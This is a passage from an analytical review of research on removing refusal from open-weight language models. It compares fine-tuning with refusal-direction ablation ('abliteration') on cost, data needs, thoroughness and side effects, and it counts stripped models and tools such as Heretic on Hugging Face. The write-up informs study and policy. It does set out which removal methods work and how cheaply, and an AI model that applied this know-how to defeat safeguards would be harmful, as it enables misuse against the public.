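This Δ is unrelated to the harmfulness score. Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, a rise of 0.75 out of a possible 0.76. On this measure, the English direction had a substantial effect in all four languages, and the Belarusian direction did in all but Bashkir, where its effect was small. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no effect even in their own languages. However, the measure is unstable when compliance starts high. In Tajik, a change of four percentage points moves it by half.

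The failure of the Bashkir and Tajik directions is not very surprising. If a model answers nearly all harmful requests in a language, comparing them with harmless ones mostly compares two sets of requests that it answers, so the difference will contain little about refusal. The model could still refuse in these languages, since compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik when Ivanova added the English direction. The refusal mechanism seems to be at least partly available, but requests in these languages rarely trigger it.

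*Minionese* reports a similar result across 18 languages and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests by the models' activations in all but the lowest-resource languages. In some of the languages where the classifier worked, the models often complied with harmful requests even though their activations contained the information about harm. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the later layers, so the models may have failed to represent the harm.

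### Many dimensions with one control

It may seem contradictory that refusal has many directions and that changing one of them is enough. The toy model shows how both can be true. Let the first number stand for harm and the second for a task beyond the model's abilities, and suppose the model refuses whenever the component along *d* = (0.6, 0.8) is above 5. A harmless request at (3, −1) has a component of 1, so the model answers it. Adding 8 to the first number gives (11, −1), and adding 6 to the second gives (3, 5). Both have a component of 5.8:

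$$11 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 5.8, \qquad 3 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 5.8$$

Either push makes the model refuse, even though the two are at right angles to each other and needed different strengths, because the decision depends only on the component along *d*. The other components still differ, and the model could use them to choose between "that would be harmful" and "I can't do that". This matches what Joad and colleagues saw.

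Removal can work the same way. A harmful request at (5, 5) has a component of 7. Setting the first number to zero lowers the component to 4, and setting the second to zero lowers it to 3, so either change prevents the refusal. Neither change affects the other number, so the two directions would count as independent even though both contribute to a single decision. The cones could therefore reflect several inputs to one decision instead of several complete refusal mechanisms. Real models spread their computation over many layers, and none of these studies shows that the models compare one number with a threshold.

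### Three readings of the single-direction claim

People sometimes take the 2024 result to support claims about control, representation and safety in general, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim that one direction is enough to control refusal has held up well for harmful requests, across several model families and in languages where models normally refuse. It holds less well for refusals unrelated to harm. These studies used open-weight models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so they don't establish whether the result extends to those systems.

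The claim that refusal is represented by only one direction is wrong for the models in these studies. Researchers have found cones of refusal directions, directions that pass a test of independence, and different directions for different kinds of refusal. Arditi and colleagues presented their direction as proof that such a direction exists, so the later findings correct a common reading of their paper more than its experiments.

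The experiments measured refusal, which is only one part of safety, so they do not support the claim that safety as a whole is one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that recognizing harm is partly separate from refusing. Ablating a refusal direction may therefore leave a model's representation of harm intact, and it does not add dangerous knowledge that the model never learned.

These differences affect how durable refusal can be. If refusal were only one direction, removing it would remove refusal entirely, and training a model to refuse for more reasons would add no protection. Even when refusal had many dimensions, the remaining directions mostly did not keep models refusing harmful requests after one was removed. The usual ways of training these models do not seem to have produced backups. A change based on English requests also carries over to other languages, so translation offers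 little protection.

The representation of harm looks more durable, because it survived fine-tuning that removed refusal. Some researchers have tried to build defences on it. But a model can recognize harm and still answer, and anyone with the weights can change how it responds to harm it recognizes. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models to comply, not to stop representing harm, so their result does not show how well the representation would survive a deliberate attack.

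## What removal costs compared with retraining

People were removing refusal from chat models by fine-tuning before anyone had identified a refusal direction. By the end of 2023, researchers had shown that this took little money and sometimes only a handful of examples. Because removal was already possible, the interpretability finding could only have made it cheaper, easier or less damaging to the rest of the model.

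### Fine-tuning results from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. OpenAI hosted the model and let customers fine-tune it by uploading example conversations. The researchers uploaded ten harmful requests, each with a harmful answer.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave the model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the share scoring 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's screening of training data did not catch the examples. They told OpenAI before publishing, so the result describes the service as it stood in 2023.

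The open-weight model in the study, Llama-2-7b-Chat, needed more examples. Ten raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 raised it to 80.3%, but 100 made no further difference. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also easily damaged refusal by accident, though far less than harmful examples did. The researchers fine-tuned both models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, as a company might when building a product. One of these collections raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

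In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a much larger open-weight model on a budget of less than $200. They trained a small set of added parameters and left the original 70 billion fixed, so a single rented graphics processor was enough. The fine-tuned model refused 5 of 520 harmful requests from a public test set. On a second set, which the researchers built, it refused 5 of 783 requests, while the original model refused 744. A person also read the fine-tuned model's answers to the second set to check for refusals with unusual wording.

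The model's scores on two general tests did not fall. It went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The researchers kept the model, the training examples and the exact method private, so anyone repeating the work would have had to produce their own examples.

### Money

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method could remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. Most of the apparent fortyfold saving over the previous year's $200 comes from comparing different things.

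The $200 covers both making the training examples and renting the processor, whereas the $5 covers computing alone. Lermen and colleagues describe the $200 as a budget for work on several models, so training the largest one alone may have cost less. The $0.20 is the price OpenAI charged for a small training job on its own machines, and it bought temporary use of a model that OpenAI could inspect or withdraw.

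Fine-tuning was also getting cheaper. In July 2024, two weeks after the refusal-direction paper came out, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) put the computing cost of ordinary fine-tuning with example answers from earlier work at under $2.50 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Source | Model | Cost | What the cost covers | Harmful example answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hosted | Under $0.20 | OpenAI's charge for training | Ten |
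| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | Computing and making the examples | Needed |
| Arditi and colleagues | A 70-billion-parameter model | Under $5 | Computing only | None |
| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 | Computing only | Needed, but already available |

The last two rows are the most comparable, because both give only the cost of computing for a model of the same size. Both figures are upper limits, so they can't establish which method was cheaper, but by mid-2024 the computing cost almost nothing either way. None of the figures includes labor, which would probably cost more than the computing in every row.

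Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests and compared the result with their own method. The fine-tuning took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Finding a refusal direction took about five minutes for models of that size, and about an hour on four processors for the largest models in their study.

### Data

The larger saving was in data. Fine-tuning for compliance needs harmful requests paired with harmful answers, whereas the refusal-direction method needs only requests, some harmful and some harmless. Researchers have published many harmful requests as test sets, and each can be as short as a sentence. Harmful answers are harder to get because someone has to write them, or generate them with a model that will, and then check that they comply.

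Arditi and colleagues assembled 243 pairs of requests and answers for their test on Llama 3 8B. They call the training straightforward, but say that a good set of pairs takes "non-trivial effort". A person who removes refusal without retraining avoids that effort, and doesn't have to write or store any dangerous text.

How much this saves depends on how complete the removal has to be. Ten pairs, which a person could write by hand, were nearly enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo but removed refusal only partly from Llama-2-7b-Chat. Examples are also reusable. Once someone has a good set, retraining another model takes only compute, and the advantage of needing no answers mostly disappears. That advantage was therefore greatest for people who had no such set and no easy way to get one.

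### Skill

The two methods require different skills. Fine-tuning is a common industrial technique with widely used software, and with a hosted service like the one Qi and colleagues used, the user only has to upload a file.

Finding the refusal direction took specialist research, but nobody had to repeat that research once it was published. Arditi and colleagues released their code, and others later wrote tools that automated the process. Removing refusal this way was simpler than fine-tuning in one respect, because it involved no training and so avoided the ways training can fail.

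Interpretability researchers therefore reduced the skill needed to remove refusal by doing the difficult part once, and programmers reduced it further by packaging the method as software. Neither step helped people who could already fine-tune a model very much, but people who could run a program and had never trained a model gained more, mostly from the software.

### How thorough each method was

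In the comparison on Llama 3 8B, the cheaper method and retraining both removed nearly all refusals. For the cheaper method, the researchers ablated the direction while the model ran, which they show is mathematically equivalent to editing it out of the weights.

| Llama 3 8B | Answers with a refusal phrase | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95% | 97% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 1% | 15% |
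| Fine-tuned | 0% | 8% |

Fine-tuning did slightly better at producing unsafe answers, perhaps because it showed the model examples of them. The comparison covers a single model.

Results for larger models varied more. In another test, Arditi and colleagues gave models with edited weights 159 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. Qwen 72B gave harmful answers 78.0% of the time. Llama 2 70B did so 62.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 4.4% of the time with Meta's default one, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidance.

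Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned this same Llama model to a refusal rate of about 1%, but the figures are not directly comparable because their test counted refusals and this one counted harmful answers. Anyone who runs the model privately can delete the instructions, but their effect shows that the edited Llama 2 could still decline when told to be careful. Qwen models responded much less to the same instructions. The 14-billion-parameter version's rate of harmful answers fell only from 84.3% to 78.0%, so the difference seems to come more from the models than from the wording.

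### Effects on standard tests

Arditi and colleagues checked whether removing refusal made their models worse at other tasks by running all 13 on six standard tests before and after the edit. Scores barely moved on five of the tests, which cover exam knowledge, science questions, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. On MMLU, scores fell by an average of about half a percentage point across the 13 models. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8%.

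Two models were exceptions. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on the mathematics test, and Yi 34B lost between one and two points on two tests. These drops were too large to attribute to chance, so a small overall effect does not guarantee a small effect on any particular model.

The result was different on the sixth test, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods. All 13 models scored lower after the edit, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 falling would have been about 1 in 8,000. Within each model family, the larger the model, the smaller the fall.

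| Family | TruthfulQA change, smallest model | TruthfulQA change, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −4.6 (1.8B) | −1.4 (72B) |
| Yi | −5.9 (6B) | −3.5 (34B) |
| Gemma | −5.4 (2B) | −2.4 (7B) |
| Llama 2 | −3.7 (7B) | −1.0 (70B) |
| Llama 3 | −3.4 (8B) | −2.3 (70B) |

This is probably because TruthfulQA overlaps with the subjects on which models are trained to be cautious, such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, then suggested reasons governments might hide the truth. Correcting a false premise seems to rely on some of the same internal mechanisms as refusing, although the two behaviors are different.

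However, they are not identical. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round rather than refusing. The fall is also not specific to weight editing, since Arditi and colleagues point out that an earlier study found the same thing after fine-tuning away a model's safeguards.

They also measured how well each version of Llama 3 8B predicted text. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, *L*, which is lower when predictions are better. It converts into the typical probability that a model assigns to each correct next token:

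$$p = e^{-L}$$

The original model's loss on its own answers to harmless requests was 0.195, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% per token. Ablating the direction lowered this to 81% and fine-tuning lowered it to 76%, so by this measure ablation changed the model's ordinary behavior less. This is probably the newer method's clearest technical advantage, although the fine-tuning was a quick comparison that nobody had optimized to preserve the model's style.

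Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama 3 8B which of five requests it should accept. It made the same choices as the original model but could not always give sensible reasons for them. It said it would turn down a request about making a weapon because this was "a factual question". Asking an edited model what it will refuse is therefore a poor way to find out.

### Changes in decisions that have no right answer

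Most standard tests check whether a model can find the correct answer, so a model's score could stay the same even if it changed in how it weighs evidence or how much confidence it expresses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes by comparing Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B each with a version that had refusal removed.

Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a set of analysts' notes and the transcript of a debate about a company, then said whether the company's shares would rise or fall over the coming week. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision:

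$$60 \times 18 \times 5 \times 4 \text{ models} = 21{,}600$$

Predicting share prices a week ahead is close to guesswork, so a consistent difference between two models is more likely to reflect inclination than skill. Market conditions could not explain the difference, because both models in each pair received identical inputs. Nothing in the task called for a refusal, and the unmodified models completed all 10,800 of their decisions without one.

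The stripped models were more optimistic than the originals. Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often after stripping (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The intervals are based on 18 independent weeks rather than thousands of independent decisions, because all the shares in a given week respond to the same market. Before collecting the data, Fafuła had registered the prediction that optimism would shift, which makes this the strongest result in the study.

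On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109 and Gemma's fell by 0.008. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. When the models had to give one sentence of evidence against their own decision, both stripped versions wrote more and used fewer words of doubt, such as "risk" or "uncertain". The counts of these words are more tentative because Fafuła settled the list after seeing the data.

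None of this made the models better investors. The stripped Gemma did better than the original when the market rose and worse when it fell, as expected from a model that bets on rises more often. Qwen's results hardly changed. The stripped models still followed the instructions almost as well as the originals, which is evidence against their just being broken.

Because directions can overlap, removing a refusal direction might also disturb whatever a model uses to weigh good news against bad. Fafuła did not examine the models' internals to check this. He also had no control with an unrelated direction removed, so the results do not show whether the effect is specific to the refusal direction or would follow from any edit of similar size.

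The same person produced both stripped models, so Fafuła concludes that the opposite shifts in confidence must come from the original models. This is plausible but not certain, because that person's exact procedure is not public and may have differed between the two. The study is also a preprint by one independent researcher and covers one task in one language. It is good evidence that these two stripped models differ from their originals in more than refusal, but it does not show how common such changes are or whether fine-tuning would cause fewer.

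### Willingness and competence

Removing refusal lets a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but it adds no knowledge. The modified model may still produce a confident-sounding answer on a subject its training didn't cover.

Arditi and colleagues, for example, asked an edited Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb. It responded with numbered steps and a list of materials that were roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb. The answer contained no refusal phrase, so the edit had succeeded by that measure, but the safety classifier correctly labelled the answer safe.

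When the direction was ablated in Llama 3 8B, only 1% of answers contained a refusal phrase but 15% were safe, so at least 14% were neither refusals nor harmful. For the fine-tuned model, the figure was 8%. Instructions that the classifier labelled unsafe might not work either.

It helps to separate the two quantities:

$$P(\text{usable answer}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{usable} \mid \text{model answers})$$

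The share of harmful requests that get a usable answer is the share the model answers (its willingness) multiplied by the share of those answers that are usable (its competence). To use invented numbers, if a model answers 5% of harmful requests and one in ten of its answers is usable, it gives a usable answer to 0.5% of them. If someone removes its refusals and it answers 99% of requests, the figure rises to 9.9%, even though the model is no more competent than before. If none of its answers were usable, the figure would stay at zero after the removal.

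Removing refusal adds no knowledge to a model, but that is only partly reassuring. Removal matters little when the model knows little, whereas refusal may be the main thing keeping a capable model's knowledge out of reach, so the same edit could release much more. A cheap removal method therefore becomes more consequential as open-weight models improve, even if the method stays the same.

The studies only partly separated willingness from competence. Arditi and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues tested willingness on harmful requests and competence on harmless ones. Their results show that the edited models kept their general abilities, which are necessary but not sufficient for competent harmful answers. A model can do well on exam questions and still get a dangerous procedure wrong. Qi and colleagues used a 1-to-5 scale, which is finer than a count of refusals but still combines willingness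 and content in one number, and the judge did not test whether the answers would work.

Fafuła separated refusal from competence more clearly, using a few sensitive questions to confirm that the stripped models rarely refused, and later market prices to check their predictions. But the predictions were harmless, so their accuracy doesn't measure competence at causing harm. To measure that, researchers would need experts to grade harmful answers for accuracy, or trials of whether people accomplish more with a stripped model than without one.

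Fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as remove refusal, whereas weight editing can only expose what the model already contains. A well-equipped group that had specialist documents and wanted a model with expertise in a narrow field would therefore still have reason to fine-tune, even though weight editing is cheaper.

### Who found removal easier

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusal from open-weight models. Even that may overstate the savings in money, since fine-tuning had reached a similar price within two weeks. The method reduced effort more substantially because it required no training and no harmful example answers. In the one direct comparison, it also changed the model's ordinary answers less than fine-tuning did.

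These savings were unimportant to an organization with technical staff. It could already afford $200, and a few days of a programmer's time would have cost more than the computing. People who use hosted models gained nothing directly.

The method was most useful to hobbyists and small groups who could run a program and rent a processor but had no collection of harmful answers to train on, especially those who wanted to modify many models. Arditi and colleagues used the same requests for all 13 models they modified. The cost figures come from models of up to about 70 billion parameters and do not cover the much larger open-weight models released since.

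Most people who use a model with its refusals removed probably download one that someone else made, usually for free. A lower removal cost therefore affects them only if it leads to more or better models of this kind. If a thousand people download a model, a removal cost of $200 comes to 20 cents per person, and a cost of $5 comes to half a cent.

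## Counts of tools, modified models and downloads

Counts of models without safeguards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, range from just over 5,000 to nearly 12,000. The lower counts cover only abliterated models, while the higher ones also include models whose safeguards were removed in other ways and some that never had refusal training. Models with their safeguards removed became far more common after 2024, but nobody knows how many people use them, or how many would exist if researchers had never found the refusal direction.

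### From research code to a paid service

People were already sharing models stripped of refusal in 2023. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that the number began to rise that summer, around the time Meta released Llama 2. Fine-tuning was the usual method, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of it. Some developers trained a model on harmful material, while others used ordinary conversations from which they had deleted the refusals.

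Abliteration began in 2024, when other people started editing released models much as Arditi and colleagues had. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reports that no abliterated models existed in 2023. In a story for WXXI News, NPR's reporters put the number at about 600 for 2024. By August 2025, Lin and colleagues were finding scripts on hosting sites for automatically making models without safeguards, by abliteration and other methods.

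The best-known automated tool is a free program called Heretic. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, tracked its popularity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Heretic had almost no stars in October 2025 and 17,800 by mid-April 2026, with most of the rise coming after February. Users had also made 1,781 copies of the code. A star is only a bookmark, and people can star a program without running it or run it without starring it, so the star count measures attention rather than use.

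Orr is a co-founder of Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that removing a model's safeguards used to take a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that now anyone with a cheap laptop could do it. This overstates the change, since Lermen and colleagues, who were not at a leading lab, did it in 2023 for under $200. Automated tools do reduce the skill required, however.

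People get the modified models and the tools openly, from Hugging Face and GitHub. In April 2026, NCITE held a workshop on Capitol Hill where members of Congress typed requests into models with refusal removed and read the answers (NCITE, 2026). One of them, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, said afterward that such software was available on "kind of the black market", but NPR points out, in the version of its story that the radio station WYSU published, that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets.

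By September 2026, people did not have to download a large model to use it with its refusals removed. Abliteration, a startup founded in Palo Alto the year before, was selling access to open-weight models modified in this way. Customers could reach them through a web browser or a programming interface, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company built its newest offering on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese lab Z.ai had released a month earlier.

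On its website, the company says it found and removed only the mechanisms behind refusal, so the model's other abilities are unchanged. This sounds like the kind of weight edit that grew out of the 2024 paper. The claim that nothing else changes goes beyond the evidence, since all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited scored lower on TruthfulQA afterward.

Gizmodo suggests that the intended customers are developers who find mainstream models too cautious. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many users complained that it refused to answer harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. The startup's co-founder told TechCrunch that he wants defenders to be able to imitate attackers and "move as fast as possible".

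Hosting a model restores some of the controls that a developer loses by releasing the weights. The company says its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers customers a configurable filter. It could also close a customer's account, which is impossible when someone runs a downloaded copy. However, SC Media reports that the company had not yet put robust identity checks in place. Hosting also gives more people access to the largest open-weight models, which need hardware that few people own.

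Smaller services preceded it. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards, many for role-play or unrestricted chat. But mainstream sellers of model access rarely offered such models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers one point of access to many companies' models.

### Repositories found by keyword

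Sokhansanj's study is the most detailed count of stripped models. He searched Hugging Face for repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of about 18 terms, including "uncensored", "unsafe", "roleplay" and the stem of "abliterated". He then removed image generators, speech recognizers and most other models that do not write text. As of September 9, 2025, 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts remained, about 0.4% of the over 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time.

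The number of new repositories per month grew most in the second half of 2024 and seemed to be leveling off by August 2025. Large increases tended to follow the release of popular new models. Sokhansanj thinks the slowdown came from a shortage of notable new models to modify.

About half of the repositories, 4,386, held versions of Meta's Llama models. Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% of the repositories created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created after, and Google's Gemma models rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the repositories used a file format designed for consumer hardware. Most of this activity therefore involved models that people could run at home, which are much weaker than the best open-weight models.

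Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models alongside five unmodified ones to check whether the models labeled as modified had actually stopped refusing. A script picked one candidate per model family, favoring large, recent models that could run locally. Each model received 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as crime, misinformation and bias. He used new requests, drafted by a language model and edited by hand, because the makers of modified models might have trained them on the public test sets.

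GPT-5 judged the answers, and both partial and full help counted as compliance. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Model size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers himself and compared five candidate judges with his labels. On whether a model had complied, GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 68.3%, so the two averages could have been quite different with Llama as the judge. GPT-5's high agreement is reassuring, but it is agreement with one person, who also wrote the categories.

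The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, so they failed to comply about one time in five. The study counted refusals, nonsense and software errors together as failures. Orr reports that six models his company abliterated complied with between 96% and 100% of 110 dangerous requests. The requests and scoring differed, and Sokhansanj's 20 models came from many makers using several methods, so the gap does not show that abliteration is more thorough than other methods. It does suggest that a downloaded model with "uncensored" in its name may be less compliant than the name implies.

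The script chose only from models that already appeared to have been modified to weaken refusal, and it took the leading candidate from each family instead of drawing at random. The 80.0% is therefore good evidence that many of these models work as advertised, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many of the 8,608 repositories contain a model with refusal removed.

### Models found through their relatives

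A keyword search misses any model whose page does not mention its lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues cite a model whose description did not say whether it had safeguards but named its training data, a public collection of harmful conversations. They inferred that the model probably had no safeguards, and when they tested it, it answered about 93% of harmful requests.

They automated this kind of inference with a graph, a network of points and links. The points were 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and the datasets behind them. A link meant that someone had made one item from another, for instance by fine-tuning a model on a dataset, merging two models, or compressing or abliterating a model. The researchers started from 1,218 models they knew lacked safeguards and 171 labelled datasets. A neural network then used the links and the text of each model's page to predict labels for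 the rest.

The method identified 11,598 models as uncensored. To check it, the researchers drew 84 of them at random and tested each one, and all 84 were. If a fraction *p* of the identified models were mistakes, the chance of finding none in 84 random draws would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 84 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest error rate that the check leaves reasonably plausible:

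$$(1 - p)^{84} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.035$$

So at most about 3.5% of the models, or roughly 400, are likely to have been wrongly identified as uncensored. The check does not measure how many uncensored models the method missed.

About two-thirds of the language models in Lin and colleagues' graph were uncensored (11,598 of 17,104), but this share can't be generalized to all language models. They put the number of language models on Hugging Face at 700,000 in June 2024, so the graph covered only a small and possibly unusual part of the site.

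Their definition also covers more than "stripped" models. It includes any model without proper safeguards, even base models that no one trained to refuse. The most downloaded model in their results, with over 19 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral with nothing removed. The research was meant to study what criminals might use, so it makes sense to include a model that can produce harmful text, but that model should not be counted among those whose refusals someone has removed.

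### Abliterated models

NPR's reporters found over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, about ten times the 2024 figure. They did not give the month of the 2024 figure. The number of models doubled about every five months if that figure is from the end of the year, or about every seven months if it is from the middle.

Some of that growth came from the growth of the site itself, which had 700,000 models in June 2024 and over 2 million by September 2025. That is about a threefold rise, or less if the first number counts only language models, so the number of abliterated models seems to have grown faster than the site's total.

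In September 2026, NCITE gave a lower figure of more than 5,000 and said it was rising steadily. The number may have fallen since May, because accounts and hosts can delete models, but that would not fit with a steady rise. More likely, the two figures come from different searches, or NCITE was repeating an older count. The figures are also technically compatible, since 6,000 is more than 5,000.

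NCITE's researchers also found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those stripped of refusal by other methods, according to NPR's reporters. If that means all other methods together, abliteration accounts for more than half of stripped models. The comparison probably overstates abliteration's share because the word is so distinctive. Almost any model with "abliterated" in its name has been abliterated, and a search will find it. A fine-tuned model might have a name that doesn't indicate its lack of refusals, as in Lin and colleagues' example, and a search for labels would miss it.

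### Why the totals differ

| Source | Date of count | What it covers | How the models were found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including base models | Links to other models and datasets | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with terms that suggest weakened refusal | Keywords | 8,608 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Hugging Face listings | Over 6,000 |
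| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | Not stated | More than 5,000 |

Read from top to bottom, the totals fall over time, but the definitions also get narrower. The table is no evidence of a decline.

Sokhansanj's keyword search can count models whose refusals were never removed. For example, it would include a model fine-tuned for better dialogue in fantasy stories and tagged "roleplay", even if its refusals were left intact. It could also include a model built to resist jailbreaks if the description mentions them. He deliberately included unclear cases to avoid missing weakly labelled models. The search still misses models whose refusals were removed but whose pages contain none of the keywords. Nobody can say which error is larger without testing each model in a random sample of repositories.

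Copies raise every total. If one person removes refusal from a model and shares it, and three others each compress it to four sizes to suit different computers, Hugging Face may list 13 repositories that all derive from one removal. Sokhansanj counted each repository as one model, and repackaging appears to be common in his data. One account, apparently run by one person who routinely converts and hosts models, had 1,593 of the repositories, or 18.5%. Lin and colleagues also counted compressed versions and replicas as separate models.

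The number of repositories is a reasonable guide to how easily people can find a model that has had refusal removed and runs on their computer. But it overstates how often someone has removed refusal from a model, perhaps by a lot.

The totals are also incomplete because they cover only Hugging Face and exclude models that people stripped of refusal and kept private. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified had spread to other hosting sites. The number of private models may grow as automated tools spread, because someone who can strip a model in a few minutes has less reason to look for one that is already shared.

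### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads in total for the modified models in his study, though 837 of the repositories had no download data. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular model with its refusals in place, had 38.4 million by itself.

The downloads were also very unevenly spread.

| Accounts, ranked by downloads | Share of all recorded downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
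| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |
| Remaining 1,283 | 14.2% |

The study's abstract attributes 60% of downloads to the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts. Sokhansanj must have meant the top 5 accounts, because the top 20 already had 85.8% of downloads. Those 20 held 54% of the repositories, and their models averaged roughly 8,000 downloads each, compared with 1,500 for everyone else's. Most downloads thus came from a few accounts, apparently run by hobbyists or small teams, though others could upload the same files if those accounts disappeared.

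A download is not a user. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and the same person may download a model many times. A programmer who rents a fresh cloud computer each morning and loads a model onto it adds about 30 downloads a month. Many people also try several models. The number of people who downloaded something is the number of downloads divided by the average per person:

$$\text{people} = \frac{\text{downloads}}{\text{downloads per person}}$$

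Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads would come from about 8.6 million people if the average were 5 downloads per person, or about 860,000 people if it were 50. Both averages are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real one.

Download counts can also understate how many people use a model. Someone who downloads a model once and builds a website on it may serve thousands of people, none of whom appear in the count. Lin and colleagues mention one role-play service that reportedly had over 14,000 active users.

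Orr's article shows how easy it is to confuse the number of downloads with the number of people downloading. Its headline has "millions" downloading dangerous models, while the text refers to thousands of altered models with millions of downloads. Only the text describes what Hugging Face records.

Download counts also do not measure how people use the models, which run on private machines that the developers cannot monitor. There are reports of criminal and extremist use, but the counts do not distinguish a fraudster's download from a novelist's or a security tester's.

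### The influence of the 2024 finding

The clearest sign of the paper's influence is the growth of abliteration. Nobody was sharing abliterated models in 2023, and within about two years of the paper there were thousands. The method comes directly from the refusal-direction work, which Lin and colleagues cite when they explain how abliteration works. It seems unlikely that as many people would have started editing weights this way if the finding had stayed private, though another group might have published something similar a little later.

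It is much less clear how many stripped models the finding added. Some people who abliterated a model would otherwise have fine-tuned one, so the finding changed their method but not the number of stripped models. Others had no training data or had never trained a model, and would not have made one otherwise. The 6,000 abliterated models include both kinds, and no one has determined how many there are of each.

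The timing of the growth is only weak evidence that abliteration enabled many new people to make models without refusal. Sokhansanj found that the number of these models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, just after the paper came out. But he links the jumps to releases of popular models, which would have attracted people who fine-tune as well. The growth had also begun a year before the paper. By the summer of 2025 it was slowing, even though removing refusal had not become any harder, so the supply of models worth modifying probably matters at least as much as the method.

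A better test would count abliterated and fine-tuned models separately each month, with copies of the same model counted once. If fine-tuned versions became rarer as abliterated ones spread, the finding mostly replaced one method with another. If fine-tuned versions kept growing at their old rate, most of the abliterated ones were probably additions. The published totals are not enough for this comparison, because Sokhansanj and Lin and colleagues combine the methods, and the figures from NPR and NCITE cover only abliteration.

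Many of these models were also made with later software rather than directly from the paper. Heretic's popularity grew rapidly in early 2026, more than a year and a half after Arditi and colleagues released their code. Its developer could not have automated abliteration before someone discovered it. But the paper had drawn in far fewer people before then, and the main change in 2026 was that the method had become more convenient.

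## Reported misuse and tests of uplift

People use models stripped of refusal for harmful purposes, but the clearest evidence concerns sexual role-play, not violence or fraud. Reports about terrorism and scams mostly repeat what people said in chat rooms and forums, and none links a completed attack or fraud to a stripped model. Researchers have tested how readily models give dangerous help and how much novices gain from it, but mostly with models whose refusal had not been removed.

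### Applications and underground forums

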